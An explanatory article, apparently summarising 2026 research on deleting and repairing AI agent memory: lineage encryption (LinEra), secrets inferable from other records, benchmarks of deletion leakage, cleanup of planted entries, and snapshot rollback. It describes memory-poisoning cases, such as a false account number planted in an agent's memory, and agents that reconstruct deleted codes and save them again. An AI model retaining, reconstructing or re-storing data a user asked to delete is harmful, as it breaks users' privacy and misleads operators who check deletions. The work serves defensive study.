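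Storage software keeps further copies. A database may mark a deleted row's space as free without overwriting it, and some vector indexes only flag a deleted vector so that searches skip it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found both problems in their tests. They also sent 60 user messages, some containing secrets, to Mem0, then used its search and delete functions to remove the memories about those secrets. Mem0 deleted 20 memories, but six secrets remained in its history database, which keeps the text of deleted entries by design.

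A harmful skill can also affect the skills an agent later builds from it. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent repeatedly built new skills from its experience with old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

### LinEra: deleting a source without finding its copies

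LinEra, proposed by Ameur and colleagues, encrypts every memory. The key to a derived memory depends on the keys to everything in the model's context when it wrote that memory. Deleting a source destroys its key, which makes every copy of its recorded descendants unreadable.

The key to a source s, such as a message, is

kₛ = F(S, tₛ)

and the key to a derived memory d with parents 1 to m is

k_d = H(k₁, …, kₘ, F(S, t_d))

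S is the store's secret state, t is the public random tag of each memory, F turns S and t into an unpredictable key, and H mixes several keys into a new one. F is puncturable, which means the software can replace S with a version that still produces the same key for every tag except the deleted one.

For Maya's message, this works as follows:

1. Maya mentions the operation. LinEra encrypts the message with the key kₛ.
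2. That evening, the agent writes a summary of the day. Her message is in the prompt, so the summary's key depends on kₛ.
3. A week later, the agent reads the summary and writes a profile entry, whose key depends on the summary's key.
4. Maya asks the agent to forget the message. LinEra punctures S at the message's tag, and nobody can compute any of the three keys again.

LinEra also encrypts embeddings in groups, with keys that depend on every member of the group. After a deletion, it rebuilds the affected groups without the deleted items, and old copies of those groups become unreadable.

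LinEra counts every visible input as a parent of the new memory, as MemLineage does in its cautious setting. Ameur and colleagues also tried recording only the three inputs whose embeddings were closest to the new memory's.

They compared the methods on LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations between two people. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in its ten conversations and had the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 write a summary and several facts for each session. After the user asked the system to forget the secrets, a simulated attacker obtained every file and the current keys.

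| Deletion method | Secrets recovered, at least in part |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 of 71 |
| LinEra, three closest inputs as parents | 13 of 71 |
| LinEra, every visible input as a parent | 0 of 71 |

Separate keys failed because the model had already copied most of the secrets into its own notes. With three parents, the attacker never recovered an exact secret but could learn what 13 of the secrets were about, for example that someone had a new door code.

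The guarantee holds only if the software has access to the whole prompt, so a tool that reads memory some other way would bypass it. An attacker can still see how many records came from a deleted message, but not what they contained.

### Why forgetting 1% of turns can erase 73% of memories

Recording every visible input erases many memories that merely shared a prompt with the deleted message. If a user deletes each turn of a conversation with probability p, and a memory depends on f turns, the chance of losing that memory is

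1 − (1 − p)ᶠ

When the agent wrote memories from windows of four turns, deleting 1% of turns should have erased about 1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9% of the memories. In the experiment, it erased 3.8%. A memory depended on slightly fewer than four turns on average, presumably because some sessions ended with a shorter window.

When the agent summarised whole sessions, the same deletions erased 73.0%. Session length alone, at about 22 turns, would give a loss of about 20%. But the model also received the three most similar earlier memories, so each new memory also depended on all the turns behind those three, including turns inherited from still earlier memories. The average memory depended on 181.5 turns.

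Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, which is too high because the number varied widely between memories. Memories from early sessions, for instance, had little earlier history. Applying the formula to each memory's actual number and averaging the results gives 77.2%, fairly close to the measured loss.

The table shows how deleting 1% of turns affected question answering. The score is F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The researchers scored only questions whose evidence the user had not deleted, so a lower score means the agent lost information it was supposed to keep.

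| | Whole sessions | Four-turn windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Derived memories erased | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Score after deletion | 13.8 | 30.7 |
| Score after rewriting lost memories | 27.9 | 31.8 |

To rewrite a summary, the model summarises the affected session or window again from the remaining turns. This took 19 minutes for 169 sessions, while the setup with four-turn windows needed only 57 windows rewritten. When the user deleted 10% of turns, the setup with session summaries lost 99.6% of its derived memories and the one with four-turn windows lost 32.7%.

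Short windows did better on every measure in these tests, even before any deletion. That may not hold for stronger models, since the largest one tested had 7 billion parameters and a better model might make more use of a long context. An agent that writes memories from four turns at a time also can't combine facts from different weeks until somebody asks a question.

Existing software may need changes before it can use LinEra without losing many memories. Mem0, for example, gives its model the last ten messages whenever it extracts facts. In the test with 60 messages, adding LinEra to Mem0 left no secrets for the attacker to find, but only three of 130 memories remained.

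### Facts that other memories still imply

LinEra can't remove information that other sources also contain. For example, Maya may have sent messages cancelling a skiing trip, asking for a room near the lift and moving two meetings to fit in physiotherapy. Together, these messages suggest an operation even though none of them mentions one.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemCut* with 456 invented secrets in 15 long conversations. For each secret, one message stated it and about eight others implied it only in combination. In one case, the user wants the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's finance chief. Separate records still show who hired the firm, who owns it, who the owner is married to and what her husband's job is.

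To measure native recovery, the researchers asked about the secret through the system's normal search. To measure residual recovery, they gave the same model every surviving record that derives from the secret's disclosure or evidence. The table shows the ranges for both measures across five memory designs and four models.

| What the system deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
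| The message stating the secret, and everything derived from it | 17–77% | 85–99% |
| The same, plus the ten messages that ranked highest in a search for the request | 10–44% | 48–86% |
| The same as the first row, plus ten messages that a model chose from the top 20 | 4–33% | 39–76% |

An operator who checks a deletion only by questioning the assistant could therefore wrongly conclude that it worked, because the search may miss the remaining evidence with one wording of a question and find it with another.

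In a smaller set of tests, deleting all 20 search results instead of ten barely helped, lowering residual recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points. Letting the model choose its ten from 60 results lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points. Deleting three well-chosen messages would have been enough for the average secret. The main problem was that the top 20 results contained only about half the evidence, because messages that imply a secret often don't resemble a request to forget it. Following names from one record to the next might find more of them.

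These rates probably overstate the risk for a typical secret. Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to have such a trail, and nobody knows how many real secrets have one. Their questions were also multiple-choice, and the residual test supplied the relevant records, whereas a thief would have to find them in the whole store.

Users don't always want a more thorough deletion either. Maya may still need a room near the lift, so the agent should show her the related memories and let her choose which to delete.

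### Comparing with an agent that never knew the secret

An agent that answers correctly after a deletion could have guessed. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *AfterDeleteBench* by testing agents in pairs. One agent received a message containing a secret code, wrote a summary of its memory and then deleted the message. The other went through the same steps with a harmless message instead.

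When asked directly, Qwen2.5-7B gave the deleted code in 68.0% of 200 cases, and in 64.0% of another 200 that used unfamiliar wording and types of code. The agents that had never received the code did not give it in any case. The rates are high partly because of the test's design, in which each summary copied the original records word for word.

A second experiment is more informative because no complete copy of the code survived. The memory held the code's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models reconstructed the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. An operator who searched the store for the full code would have found nothing and might have wrongly concluded that the deletion had worked.

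Recovery fell to zero when the software also removed every entry with a recorded link to the deleted message and rebuilt summaries from the remaining entries. Like LinEra, this method depends on a complete record of where each entry came from, which the benchmark supplied.

Saleh and colleagues also found that a scoring error can make a failed deletion look successful. In one setup, the scoring program recorded no recovered codes for Mistral and Phi-3, although about three quarters of their replies contained the right code. The program missed them because the prompt had asked for a different answer format from the one it read.

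An agent can also put deleted information back into its own memory by saving an answer that contains it. In 76 cases where Qwen had recovered the code, it gave the code again in a new session 64 times without the saved answer and all 76 times with it. The effect was smaller or absent in the other two models. A filter that stopped the agent from saving the exact code prevented this, but it couldn't undo the first disclosure or remove what was already stored.

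### Removing planted entries and keeping the rest

Wiping the whole memory after an attack would remove everything useful along with the planted entry. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a repair as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the planted claim and kept every legitimate memory on a checklist.

Their benchmark has 310 cases. In one example, a document gives payment details that are valid only until 30 June, but the agent saves them without the date. The researchers ran the cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. Wherever the planted claim had reached memory, they gave the agent a general cleanup prompt that didn't identify the bad entry.

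On average, the agents removed the planted claim in 86.3% of these cases and kept all the required memories in 62.5%. They did both in only 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, they removed the claim but lost at least one required memory.

Repair success depended heavily on the combination of agent, memory system and model. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, repair succeeded in 93.3% of cases on OpenClaw but only 24.0% on HERMES. The lowest rate, 21.2%, also came from A-MEM on HERMES, with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Operators therefore can't assume that a memory system that is easy to repair with one agent will be easy to repair with another.

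The tests ran each case once per combination. Another model judged most of the outcomes and agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time. An investigator who knows which entry is bad should do better than an agent with a general instruction. Even so, it makes sense to copy the memory before a repair and compare it with the repaired version.

### Restoring the whole store

If nobody knows which entries are bad, an operator can return the entire memory to a time before the attack. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of the complete memory at every write. Restoring a snapshot replaces the current memory and cuts off all later versions. Restoring doesn't require a record of where each memory came from.

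Maya's month might have looked like this:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 June | Maya mentions her knee operation |
| 2 June | The agent saves the note with the false account number |
| 9 June | Maya has the agent forget the operation |
| 16 June | Maya saves her colleagues' dietary requirements |
| 23 June | The agent pays the deposit and emails the hotel a confirmation |
| 24 June | Maya discovers the fraud, and the operator restores the snapshot from 1 June |

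The rollback removes the false account number, but it also removes the dietary requirements. The operator could copy the memory before the rollback and restore legitimate entries after checking them. Lin and colleagues also describe a more selective repair, which traces what depended on the fault, keeps independently supported entries and redoes only the affected steps. It used fewer resources and improved immediate recovery, but some faults came back.

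ChronoMem restores only the agent's memory, so the email stays in the hotel's mailbox and Maya has to take up the payment with her bank. The rollback may also remove the agent's record of having sent the email, and the agent could then send it again. A separate log of completed actions that isn't rolled back would prevent this.

Choosing the right snapshot is also difficult. ChronoMem accepts requests in ordinary language, such as undoing a particular update, and searches short descriptions of each version for the best match. Its first choice was exactly right for 20.5% of requests on the LoCoMo benchmark and, according to the table of results, 33.4% on the MemoryAgentBench benchmark. A wrong choice can destroy good data because a restore cuts off later versions. An operator would do better to select the version by its date and identifier, and inspect it before restoring it.

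Restoring a snapshot still works better than telling the model to ignore what came later. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36.1 on LoCoMo after a rollback, but only 19.3 when it received the full history with an instruction to answer as if the later part hadn't happened.

### When a rollback brings back deleted data

The snapshot from 1 June also contains the message about Maya's operation, which she deleted on 9 June. The rollback requirement of Lin and colleagues covers this case. Written as a formula, it is

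L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Here Mₜ is the current memory, t₀ is the time of the snapshot, and L is the part of memory the agent can use. Pₜ applies the current deletions and access permissions. In Maya's case, the operator has to remove the operation message and everything derived from it before the agent reads the restored memory.

The operator therefore needs a list of deletions and permission changes that stays unchanged during a rollback. The list should identify deleted items without repeating their text, or it becomes another copy of the deleted data.

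Su and colleagues don't address deletion requests, and their design makes such requests harder to carry out. If the agent writes to memory 100 times between Maya's message and her request to forget it, about 100 snapshots contain the message.

LinEra could solve much of this problem if the snapshots held only encrypted memories and the operator stored S somewhere else. One puncture would then make the message unreadable in all 100 snapshots, even after a restore. This works only if the operator never keeps or restores an old copy of S, because that copy could still decrypt everything deleted since it was made. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping S in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys. Neither paper tests the two systems together, and the operator would still have to reapply permissions separately.

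LinEra's deletions are also permanent, which is a drawback while an attack is under investigation. The operator could first hide the suspect entries from the agent's search and keep a restricted copy, then erase them once investigators no longer need the evidence.

To test a rollback, Lin and colleagues propose asking the same probing questions before the deletion, after it and after the rollback. If the agent answers questions about Maya's operation in the first and third rounds but not in the second, the rollback has restored the deleted information.
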